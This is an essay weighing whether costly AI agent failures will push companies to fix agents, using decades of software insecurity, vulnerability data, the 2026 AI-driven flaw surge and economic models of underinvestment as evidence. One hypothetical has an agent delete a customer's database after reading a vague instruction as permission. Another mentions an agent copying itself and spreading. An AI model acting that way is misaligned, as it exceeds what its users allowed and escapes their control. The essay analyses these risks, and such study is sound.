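# Persistent software insecurity as evidence on whether AI agent failures will correct themselves

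## The argument and what would count as evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. An agent asked to arrange a trip, for example, may compare flights, fill in the airline's form and pay with a stored card. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, and quite a few people expect the expense to make agents safe. They reason that a company whose product keeps damaging its customers' files will lose customers, so it will find and fix the cause. The strong form of this expectation, the self-correction argument, is that costly small failures will lead companies to make AI agents safe before a catastrophic failure occurs.

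Software security is the usual counterexample to the claim that expensive failures correct themselves. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student had written as an experiment, crippled the early internet. Criminals and foreign governments have kept breaking into computers since, at great cost to their victims, yet software makers still ship new products with the same kinds of flaws. The expense of failures may therefore not be enough to make AI agents safe.

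Suppose a hotel buys booking software that shows another guest's details to anyone who changes one digit in a reservation's web address. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner does not want. If someone uses the flaw to copy the guest list, the hotel has suffered a breach, which is unauthorised access to data or systems. The guests were not party to the software's sale, so the harm to them is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction.

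Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, as when a restaurant that served spoiled fish has to pay its customers' hospital bills. A market failure occurs when each party acts in its own interest and the result is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In overfishing, for example, every boat on a lake takes what it can, the stock collapses, and all the crews end up with less than they would have had under a shared limit.

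Lawyers already ask who should pay when an agent does harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes agents as systems that interact with their environment independently, often with little or no human oversight. Neither the developer nor the deployer (the business that uses the agent) can fully anticipate what it will do, so it is an open question whether either should be liable.

### The self-correction argument

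The argument has four steps.

1. Failures of AI agents cost money.
2. The cost reaches the company that made the agent.
3. The company can find the cause of a failure and fix it.
4. The fix also prevents the catastrophic version of the failure.

In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes a customer's database because it read a vague instruction as permission. The customer loses a week of work, cancels the contract and demands a refund. The maker's engineers trace the deletion to the way the agent handles vague instructions, and they retrain it. Years later, a far more capable agent running part of an electricity grid gets a vague instruction and asks a human what it means. This outcome depends on every earlier step. It might not follow if the customer simply accepted the loss, or if the engineers blocked only the command that deleted the database. The small failure also has to come first, early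 enough for somebody to act on it.

The best-known defence of a view close to this one is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of it. As they put it, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They write that "market forces will provide an adequate incentive" to prevent accidents in many cases, with safety regulation to fill the gaps.

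They also argue that small failures will come first, because an organisation will not hand a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical work. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with a factory.

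Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and was on course to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, with the commercial cost still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of this commercial success and failure. They may be right, but four companies make a small sample. The mechanism is also partly regulatory, since they say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

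It would therefore be unfair to attribute the pure version of the argument to them. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, and list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say these happened because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and because consumers find it hard to assess how safe a product is. They add social media as a recent case in which market forces arguably fell short, partly because its harms, unlike a car crash, were hard to trace back to the product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

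They name three ways their optimism about accidents could prove wrong. The competitive gains from AI might be so large that companies race regardless. One company might be so big that its accident brings down much of society, and its later bankruptcy would do little to help. The third risk, which they treat as speculative, is that an obscure deployer loses control of an agent that copies itself and spreads.

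Their later statements are consistent with this. In a 2025 conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety "is amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary steps such as a pause in AI development. The Berkman Klein Center's notice *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces an essay in which he and Kapoor describe the downsides of such steps. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling for a broad portfolio of defences and serious institutional reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They named resilience, roughly society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence. Someone who trusted companies to correct themselves would see much less need for resilience.

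AI companies make their own version of this argument. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described "synergies" between safety work and sales, explaining that "Businesses value trust and reliability." A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure, which is an example of step 2 working. But the same article attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance at tasks such as coding, and suggests that price could matter more as rival models catch up. Two months later, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amodei had admitted his company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

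Much of what these customers pay for is also fairly narrow. They want a model that follows instructions and seldom makes things up, because they notice when it doesn't. The doubts are strongest about step 4, whether that demand also leads to protection against rare and very large failures. Pointers Gone Wild's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) describes how trust rises as models improve, and the danger rises with it. The first coding agents struggled to write more than a few functions without an error, but current ones can chain complex commands and search for vulnerabilities unaided. If that is right, visible small failures become rarer just as the possible damage grows. The argument is based on experience with the tools, not on measurements.

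Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* raises a related worry about near misses, small harms which reveal that a much larger harm of the same kind was possible. Suppose an agent does $50,000 of damage in an episode that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. If a court makes the developer compensate the victim, the developer pays $50,000. But the expected cost of the larger harm was $10 million, 200 times as much, and nobody could collect the $1 trillion if it happened. So step 2 can work as the law intends and still give the developer too weak a reason to act. The article proposes making developers liable for creating the uninsurable risk itself.

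Participants in a LessWrong discussion under *Tim Hua's Shortform* considered whether AI systems will correct their own overconfidence. One thought the error so easy to notice that either humans or the AI would fix it. Another saw perhaps a 30% chance that the first dangerous systems will be much worse than people at learning from mistakes, and suspected that curing overconfidence might damage their other abilities. Both views are guesses, but the second exposes a gap in step 3, because a company may find the cause of a failure and leave it alone if the fix makes the product worse. Sean Goedecke, an engineer who works on AI evaluations at GitHub, compares the enthusiasm for language models to the early enthusiasm for nuclear power. He suspects that people will learn the real lessons only the hard way, which implies that they will learn them too late.

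### The objection from software

Jen Easterly directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until January 2025. In *The End of Cybersecurity* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), she argues that the United States has a software quality problem and that the cybersecurity industry exists largely to compensate for it. Most intrusions succeed through well-known, preventable defects. Chinese state hackers have used the same types of flaw as the Morris worm to break into telephone networks, transport systems and power utilities. She argues that software makers leave such flaws in place because security is not profitable.

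People who blame incentives usually offer four explanations, for each of which economists have a formal version:

- Sellers write disclaimers into their contracts, terms by which they refuse or cap liability for defects, so the bill for a breach goes to someone else.
- Much of the harm falls on outsiders, who had no say in which software the buyer chose or how much the buyer paid for security.
- A maker that reaches the market first can win customers whom a slower and more careful rival will struggle to win back.
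- Buyers cannot judge how secure a product is, so they will not pay extra for security, and a maker that spends money on it cannot earn the money back.

Easterly relies on most of these. Buyers have to take the maker's word, makers therefore compete on price, speed and convenience, and US law sets no enforceable baseline and no penalty for insecure products. She does not conclude that AI will go the same way. She expects AI to help repair old software that has been too expensive to rewrite, and she wants government and investors to change the incentives while that chance lasts. To get from her article to a prediction about agents takes a further claim. The whole objection, laid out, is this:

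1. Software stayed insecure despite decades of costly breaches.
2. Incentives are the main reason.
3. The makers and buyers of AI agents face the same incentives.

The objection needs all three. Someone who gave the first claim a probability of 80%, and each later claim 80% on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, would give the objection as a whole about 51%. (The four steps of the self-correction argument, on the same terms, come to 41%.)

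If software did become much more secure, there is no long failure to explain, and software may even be an example of slow self-correction. A historical account in Lawfare suggests that it did, reporting that vulnerability fell across the whole system after companies and policymakers pushed Microsoft into very large changes. It quotes Scott Shapiro's book *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* on the 8,500 employees who stopped developing Windows features while security engineers retrained the staff for two months. The source of the pressure matters a good deal, because pressure from angry customers would fit the self-correction argument, while government pressure would be closer to regulation.

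Software may also have stayed insecure mainly because securing it is hard. *Security Mindset*, an essay that applies lessons from software to AI, describes a tester who reported the same flaw to one vendor every year. The flaw let an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. Each year the vendor wrote a more complicated filter against the latest attack and left the cause alone. Weak incentives could explain this, but so could ignorance, since the tester adds that the software industry took a long time to understand what a correct fix looked like. Fines and lost contracts would not have supplied that knowledge quickly. If ignorance was the main problem, the objection from incentives fails, but the makers of agents may not know how to fix the causes of failure either, which would threaten step 3 directly.

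Finally, even if bad incentives made software insecure, they might be absent from the market for agents. A hotel may never learn that its booking system leaks data, but it will soon learn that its agent has double-booked forty rooms, and it will bear the loss itself. If most agent failures are like the double-booking, buyers can judge the product and have good reason to switch to another, whereas the software record is a good guide if most are like the leak. Researchers also disagree about whether failures that need no attacker differ in kind from security flaws.

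Refuting the objection would not prove the self-correction argument. The software record is evidence mainly on steps 2 and 3, which concern who bears the losses and whether makers fix causes or symptoms. It provides little evidence on step 4.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single study covers the whole objection. The evidence comes in eight kinds, and each has a blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
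|---|---|---|
| Measurements of flaws and attacks | Whether software has become more secure | Why it did or did not; counts also rise when more people look for flaws |
| Economic models | How sensible sellers and buyers can end up with insecure products | Whether real ones do, and how large the effect is |
| Laboratory markets | Whether quality falls when buyers cannot see it and other conditions stay the same | Whether large companies with reputations to protect behave like the participants |
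| Share-price studies | What investors expect a breach to cost the company | Losses to outsiders, or whether the company fixed the cause |
| Legal changes | Whether companies act differently once a cost moves onto them | What a different law would do, or the same law in another industry |
| Histories of reform | What pushed an organisation to change, and how long it took | What would have happened without the push |
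| Engineering data | Whether a method removes a class of flaw, and at what price | Whether companies will adopt it when it does not pay |
| Comparisons between industries | Whether software is safer where regulators demand proof before sale | Whether regulation is the reason, since aircraft and phone apps differ in much else |

The objection's claim that software stayed insecure would be much weaker if the old types of flaw were disappearing from new products and attackers had to spend much more to break in, without any law having forced the change. A raw count of reported vulnerabilities is weak evidence either way.

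The claim about incentives is harder to test, because costs, laws and engineering methods tend to change together. The clearest evidence against it would be a place or an industry where makers had to pay for the harm their flaws caused, over many years, and still shipped flawed software at the same rate as everyone else. Improvement after a new tool made secure code cheaper to produce would be more ambiguous, because it would show that cost had mattered, and cost is part of a maker's incentive.

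The useful evidence about agents is commercial. It includes whether makers accept or disclaim liability in their contracts, whether buyers can tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one before something goes wrong, whether buyers switch after a failure, and who bears the loss. If makers routinely paid for failures and buyers quickly left the worst products, the comparison with software would provide only weak evidence about agents, however bad the software record was.

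## Whether software has become more secure

The objection's first claim, that software stayed insecure, depends partly on whether the old types of flaw are disappearing from new products. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Easterly used to direct, published a review of the causes of attacks in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. CISA intended it as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery of flaws became widespread, according to the announcement in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

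Most compromises in those two years took little skill. CISA found that opportunistic criminals had mostly scanned the internet for exposed systems with known flaws, according to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026). The same few coding errors repeatedly caused those flaws.

### The same types of flaw

Three public lists cover software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities contains only flaws that attackers have used. MITRE, a US nonprofit, sorts flaws by the underlying mistake and each year ranks the 25 worst types by how common and severe they are.

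MITRE calls a type of vulnerability "stubborn" if it has appeared in that Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Stubborn types account for 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue. A 2007 MITRE report called vulnerabilities "unforgivable" if they came from a well-documented mistake and had an obvious line of attack and a trivial exploit. CISA returned to that report and found that three of today's ten most common types would already have been unforgivable in 2007.

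The 41.5% figure is only limited evidence that software remains insecure. It covers the whole catalogue, which includes a Windows flaw from 2002, so it doesn't show a trend. Types of flaw also count as stubborn because they have been common for years, and common types can be expected to make up a large share of attacks. The Top 25 will always list 25 types, and its ranking would not change if every type became half as common.

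MITRE's ranking of exploited flaws reflects actual harm more closely than the general ranking does. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* scored 182 recent entries from CISA's catalogue by type, and the result differs a lot from the general ranking.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank in the 2025 Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | The program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command | 1 | 9 |
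| Use after free | The program uses memory it has already given up | 2 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside the memory set aside for it | 3 | 5 |
| Missing authentication | A critical function never checks who is using it | 4 | 21 |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | An attacker's text becomes a database command | Outside the top 10 | 2 |

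MITRE warns that some kinds of attack are hard to detect, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, three of the ten entries on the list of exploited flaws are memory errors, the broad family that includes a flaw the Morris worm used.

CISA says these types persist because of organisational culture and makers' slow adoption of its design advice. It is not a neutral judge, having campaigned for that advice for years, but the table partly supports its explanation. Putting a login in front of a critical function requires no new research, yet missing authentication still ranks fourth. Memory errors are a harder case, because removing them for good may mean rewriting old programs in another language, which takes time and money even for a company that wants to do it.

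CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws grew faster in 2025. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* reports that CISA added 187 flaws in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Of the flaws added in 2025, 94 had been public since 2024 or earlier. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of breaches found that exploiting a vulnerability had become the most common way into a network. This is a ranking, so it could have changed because attackers got worse at stealing passwords. Not every such breach counts against the software's maker either, who may have issued a fix that the customer never installed. But neither source contains any sign that attackers are running out of flaws to use.

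### Why counts of flaws mislead

Disclosures rose from roughly 40,000 in 2024 to 48,185 in 2025, according to Trend Micro (2026), but that rise doesn't by itself show that software became less secure. A flaw is counted only when somebody finds and reports it, so the total grows with the amount of code in the world and the effort people put into searching it. A dip often means that people went on holiday or fell ill, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

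Reporting habits also distort the count, and a high count can reflect honest reporting. The Linux kernel team assigns identifiers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the principle that any bug could be one (jericho.blog, 2026). The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh) listed disclosures by vendor for the first half of 2026. Linux had the most, with 2,308, while Microsoft had 843. He took this as a sign that other vendors report only the flaws they feel like reporting. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had 495, and he congratulated its makers for taking responsibility.

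The CVE programme has also allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, which raises the number issued even if the software has not changed. For this reason, the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock shows disclosed and exploited flaws side by side but does not divide one by the other.

Counts of fixes differ even for a single release. For Microsoft's July 2026 release, Tenable's *Microsoft's July 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 569 CVEs* (2026) counts 569, Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* counts 575, and Cisco Talos (2026), a threat research group, counts 622. Microsoft's products contain components from other makers, and anyone counting has to decide what to leave out. iTnews' *Microsoft's July security patch fest brings on the 'bug apocalypse'* (2026) mentions a further 480 flaws in Chromium, the browser engine inside Microsoft Edge.

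The public count of flaws can even rise while a program improves. Suppose a payroll program contains 8,000 undiscovered flaws. Each year its programmers add 400, and researchers find 300, which the maker fixes. The public count is low, but the program gains a net 100 flaws a year. Then a new tool finds 4,000 in one year, and the maker fixes them all. The count rises about thirteenfold, but the program ends the year with 3,600 fewer flaws.

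### Old code, exploit prices and the best products

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter avoided part of this problem in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by following a fixed body of code. They tracked OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They counted any code already present in the first of those versions as foundational. If old code had practically endless flaws, people should have kept reporting them at the same rate.

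The rate at which people reported flaws fell, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. OpenBSD's old code was getting safer, but slowly. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found, and 62% of all the flaws reported during the study had been there at the start. Ozment and Schechter could not control for how hard people searched, so some of the decline might reflect waning interest. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since few commercial products get that much scrutiny. Even so, in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which was already there during Ozment and Schechter's study.

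Another measure of security is the price of a working exploit (a tool that uses a flaw to get in), which should rise as a product becomes harder to break into. In 2019, the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a method of breaking into an iPhone or Android phone. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhones and up to $5 million for Android. These are advertised prices, and they depend on demand as well as difficulty, since governments with bigger budgets will bid more. They also predate the AI models of 2026, which may have made exploits cheaper to produce. Still, an attacker who could easily break into a new iPhone would have no reason to pay millions for an exploit.

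The leading phones and browsers improved by other measures too. Google's threat researchers counted about a third fewer zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker knows of them) in browsers in 2024 than in 2023, and about half as many in phones, though these counts are small and can swing from year to year. Android's memory errors also fell steeply as its developers moved new code to a safer language. The security company Cyble found that CISA added fewer exploited Android and Adobe flaws to its list in 2025 than in 2024, although Apple and Chromium each still had five or more.

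The claim that software stayed insecure is too strong if it covers every product. A few rich companies made their phones and browsers much harder to attack, but attackers had other targets. From January to August 2026, 14% of the exploited flaws that Google tracked were in edge and security appliances, the equipment at the border of a company's network, some of which is meant to keep attackers out (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Software as a whole stayed easy enough to attack that criminals with ordinary skills could make a living from known flaws.

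### The flood of 2026

After Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems began to find flaws faster than companies could fix them. The number of flaws disclosed that year far exceeded the central forecast. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, had predicted about 60,000, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025.

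Microsoft's monthly releases show the change most clearly. The company used to fix about 100 flaws a month, but its July release fixed 622 by Talos's count, a record at the time. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports 1,093 in November and says Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them.

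Attacks did not increase as much as disclosures of flaws. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026), a small technology site's analysis of Microsoft's data, found that the number of flaws Microsoft marks as exploited had decreased slightly. Researchers who looked at all vendors found that exploitation had increased, but in the broadest count it increased much less than disclosures did.

| Who counted | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws |
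|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, all makers, via Hinton | Up 105% in a year | Additions to CISA's catalogue up 37% |
| Google, all makers, via Greig | 5,045 in January 2026, 10,740 in August | 141 from January to August, 127 in all of 2025 |
| KBY Technologies, Microsoft only, January to November | 5,552, up from 1,178 a year earlier | 21, down from 23 |

Google's figures are the most worrying of the three. They show about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 11 in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing a program before and after the patch, then target customers who have not yet updated. Early in 2026 an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had started by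 the seventh day.

The surge seems to have exposed a large stock of existing flaws. Microsoft's products cannot have become nearly five times as flawed within a year, so most of the flaws AI found must already have been there, in some of the most heavily used and attacked software in the world. Some may be in new code, and some are minor. Trend Micro notes that the share of disclosed flaws rated critical has roughly halved. But Microsoft's critical flaws rose from 149 to 628 in the KBY Technologies count, so some of the additional flaws are serious. These findings are probably the best single piece of evidence for the objection's first claim, because decades of breaches had not led one of the richest software companies to find these flaws, or at least to fix them.

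The surge in discovered flaws is also the start of their removal, at least from the makers' own code. The Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, which is why Dontje (2026) is titled *There's only so much code*. By November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. Microsoft's total also fell between October and November, though a single month is weak evidence.

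After software makers fix flaws in their code, customers still have to install the fixes. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News, "We don't have a correction system that's equally sped up" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Rushing security fixes may cause problems too. Between 12 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and several others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the NSA blamed hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. The evidence for this is thin. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, examined nine of the failures and found explicit reports of a security patch behind only one, the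 NSA's. The air traffic failure seems to have followed the installation of a new router, and the one at the payroll company Workday began when its disaster recovery site wrote to live databases by mistake. Hurried patching can clearly break systems, as it did at the NSA, but it has not been shown to explain all of that week's failures.

The surge is weaker evidence about why the flaws had lasted so long. Microsoft may have lacked a sufficient reason to find them, since it could have paid for more human searching at any time in the past twenty years, or the work may have been too hard without a tool this good. Software makers are now mostly fixing flaws one at a time, and CISA's complaint was that they don't address whole types of flaw. If programmers keep making the same mistakes, new code will replace the flaws that have been fixed with new ones, possibly quickly, since AI now writes so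 much of that code.

Ozment and Schechter's method could show whether software has become more secure. Once AI models have searched the same old programs several times, reports of flaws in that code should decline. The useful measure will then be the number of flaws per line in code written after 2026. If that rate has not fallen, software makers will have fixed old products without learning to build better ones.

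## Economic models of why sellers underinvest in security

Economists have mostly asked why a competent, well-informed company might choose to leave flaws in its code, though carelessness might explain why Microsoft left so many old ones. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives explain at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does.

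Anderson's first example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. Anderson concludes that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

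The comparison covers only four countries and has no experimental controls, and the banks surely differed in other ways. It also gives some support to the view that failures correct themselves, because epidemics of fraud eventually ended the European banks' complacency, though after heavy losses.

*Economics*, a chapter in a later textbook by Anderson, reports that patterns of cybercrime stayed remarkably stable through the 2010s, even as phones replaced laptops and servers moved to the cloud. If particular technical weaknesses were the main cause of cybercrime, replacing most of the technology should have changed these patterns more.

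### Buyers who cannot tell

Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of used cars to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, the price drops to $1,000.

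Software works the same way once production costs are included. Suppose half of all programs are secure and half are insecure. Buyers value a secure program at 100 and an insecure one at 60, and the secure one costs 85 to make and the insecure one 50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay 80, the average value, so the maker of a secure program loses 5 on every copy and leaves the market. Buyers then pay 60 for the remaining insecure programs, whose makers still earn 10 a copy.

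This is a market failure in the strict sense. A buyer would have paid 95 for a program known to be secure, and its maker would have earned 10. That sale never happens, although it would have created 15 of value, compared with 10 for the sale of an insecure program.

The result depends on the numbers. If five programs in eight were secure, buyers would pay 85 and the makers of secure programs would break even. But a software maker, unlike the owner of a used car, chooses the quality of what it sells. Any of these makers could stop securing its program, save 35 a copy and keep charging 85 until buyers noticed. A market that starts out mostly secure may therefore not stay that way.

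One remedy is to have an expert test the product and publish the result. Anderson thinks this can work if the tester relies on the result, as when the US government evaluated products for its own use under the Orange Book standard. Under a later scheme, the Common Criteria, vendors pay a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, so they have a reason to shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are likely to be the worst ones, so they don't show how often evaluations go wrong.

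Reputation is another remedy. It works better for experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use, than for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't reliably judge even after using them. The person choosing a product may also have little reason to care about its quality. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be defective from well-known suppliers, because nobody gets fired for doing so if the product fails.

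### Harm to outsiders

A perfectly informed buyer would still pay little to protect strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Someone might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to keep that computer from being used against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks the traffic comes from, since they could press their users to install protection or include it in the subscription.

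A software vendor faces a similar choice when it finds a flaw shortly before release. Suppose the fix costs $3 million, the delay costs another $4 million, and fixing the flaw prevents $10 million of expected harm. If the vendor bears 20% of the harm, it would spend $7 million to save itself $2 million, so it ships the product with the flaw. Fixing the flaw saves the vendor money only if it bears more than 70% of the harm. At 80%, for example, it spends the same $7 million to save itself $8 million, so it fixes the flaw.

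In both cases, fixing the flaw leaves society at least $3 million better off. The gain may be larger, because part of the cost of delay is probably sales that go to a rival, which are not lost to society. This also suggests that a rule binding every vendor could do more than the same pressure on one. If all vendors had to fix such flaws before release, each would lose few customers by delaying. With the cost of delay near zero, a vendor that bore more than 30% of the harm would fix the flaw.

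The vendor's share of the losses depends on what its customers know as well as on the law. Customers will pay less for a product they can see is risky, so the vendor bears part of their expected losses through the lower price. When they can't see the risk, they pay full price, and if the contract also disclaims liability, the vendor bears little of their losses, much as it bears little of the harm to outsiders.

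The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) applies the reasoning to the whole private sector, which may rationally invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society. If the underinvestment is rational, better information or training for managers would not close the gap.

### Selling first and fixing later

The $4 million cost of delay could be much higher in a market with network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Anderson describes how this favoured the PC over the Mac. Developers who expected the PC to sell better wrote programs for it first, those programs attracted more buyers, and the buyers attracted more developers. Customers who switch also have to replace the compatible products they have bought and learn to use new ones. Such markets tend to end up with one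 dominant firm, so a careful vendor that delays its product by a year can lose the whole market.

Anderson therefore defends what he calls the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", as perfectly rational in many such markets. He similarly argues that Windows 95 and 98 had weak security because a new platform has to attract developers, and strict access controls would have made their work harder.

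Patches make early release even more attractive. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers install it, so a $200,000 patch works out at $200 per customer for a thousand customers and 2 cents for ten million. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model, by contrast, has to pay to repair every car. The software vendor therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and repair it once the market has grown.

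In the model, however, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from using a product early and the monopolist collects only part of that gain. When Arora and colleagues add a competitor, the firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. That firm releases a product with more bugs but also invests more in patching it.

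So a buggy first version can benefit everyone, at least if the bugs are ordinary ones. A spreadsheet that crashes only annoys its users until it is patched, but no patch can undo the harm when a booking system leaks its guest list. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, by August and Niculescu (2013), notes that software producers increasingly use customers' error reports to find defects. This gives producers another reason to release early, but relying on these reports works badly for security, since an attacker who finds a vulnerability won't report it.

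In the formal model in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011), how well liability works depends heavily on how much losses vary among customers, while patches can help regardless of that variation if they cost little to write or install. There is also some real-world evidence that competition affects repairs. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that the time to patch depended on both direct rivals with the same flaw and vendors in other markets who shared it.

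### What a firm spends on protecting itself

Some insecurity would remain even if nobody could push costs onto anybody else. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect its own information, such as a customer list. The firm chooses its spending, z, to make this quantity as large as possible:

net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

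Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security, and S is the lower chance after it spends z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Each extra dollar reduces S by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

One of their examples has an L of $400,000 and a system that every attack would penetrate. Spending $100,000 on security halves an attack's chance of success, spending $200,000 cuts it to a third, and so on. The last column below adds a hypothetical $1.2 million of expected harm to outsiders, which falls in proportion to the attack's chance of success.

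| Firm's spending | Chance an attack succeeds | Spending plus the firm's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $100,000 | 50% | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $200,000 | 33% | $333,000 | $733,000 |
| $300,000 | 25% | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| $400,000 | 20% | $480,000 | $720,000 |

The firm does best by spending $100,000 and accepting that half of all attacks will succeed. If it counted the harm to outsiders, it would spend $300,000. Even at that level, which is best for everyone, a quarter of attacks would succeed, so a breach alone does not prove that anyone underinvested.

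Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, in two broad families of cases, a firm should never spend more on extra protection than about 37% of the loss it would expect without it. They also find that, in one of these families, protecting the most vulnerable systems can cost so much that the firm does better to leave them alone and spend the money on moderately vulnerable ones. This could explain some of the old, obviously flawed equipment on company networks without assuming ignorance or bad faith.

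The 37% figure, however, rests on the assumption that a firm can buy security in small amounts with no upfront cost. But replacing an old program written in an unsafe language may cost a great deal before it delivers any benefit. Gordon and Loeb leave open whether the figure holds for other plausible relationships between spending and security.

### Insecurity worth tolerating

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, goes further and argues that most of the insecurity people complain about is tolerable. He accepts much of the evidence that Easterly uses for the opposite conclusion. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he agreed that experts have known the standard protections for decades and that these could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He says organisations didn't adopt them because cybersecurity "has simply not been very important". Civilian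 businesses mostly deal with ordinary crime and mistakes, and a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" seems remote from their daily work.

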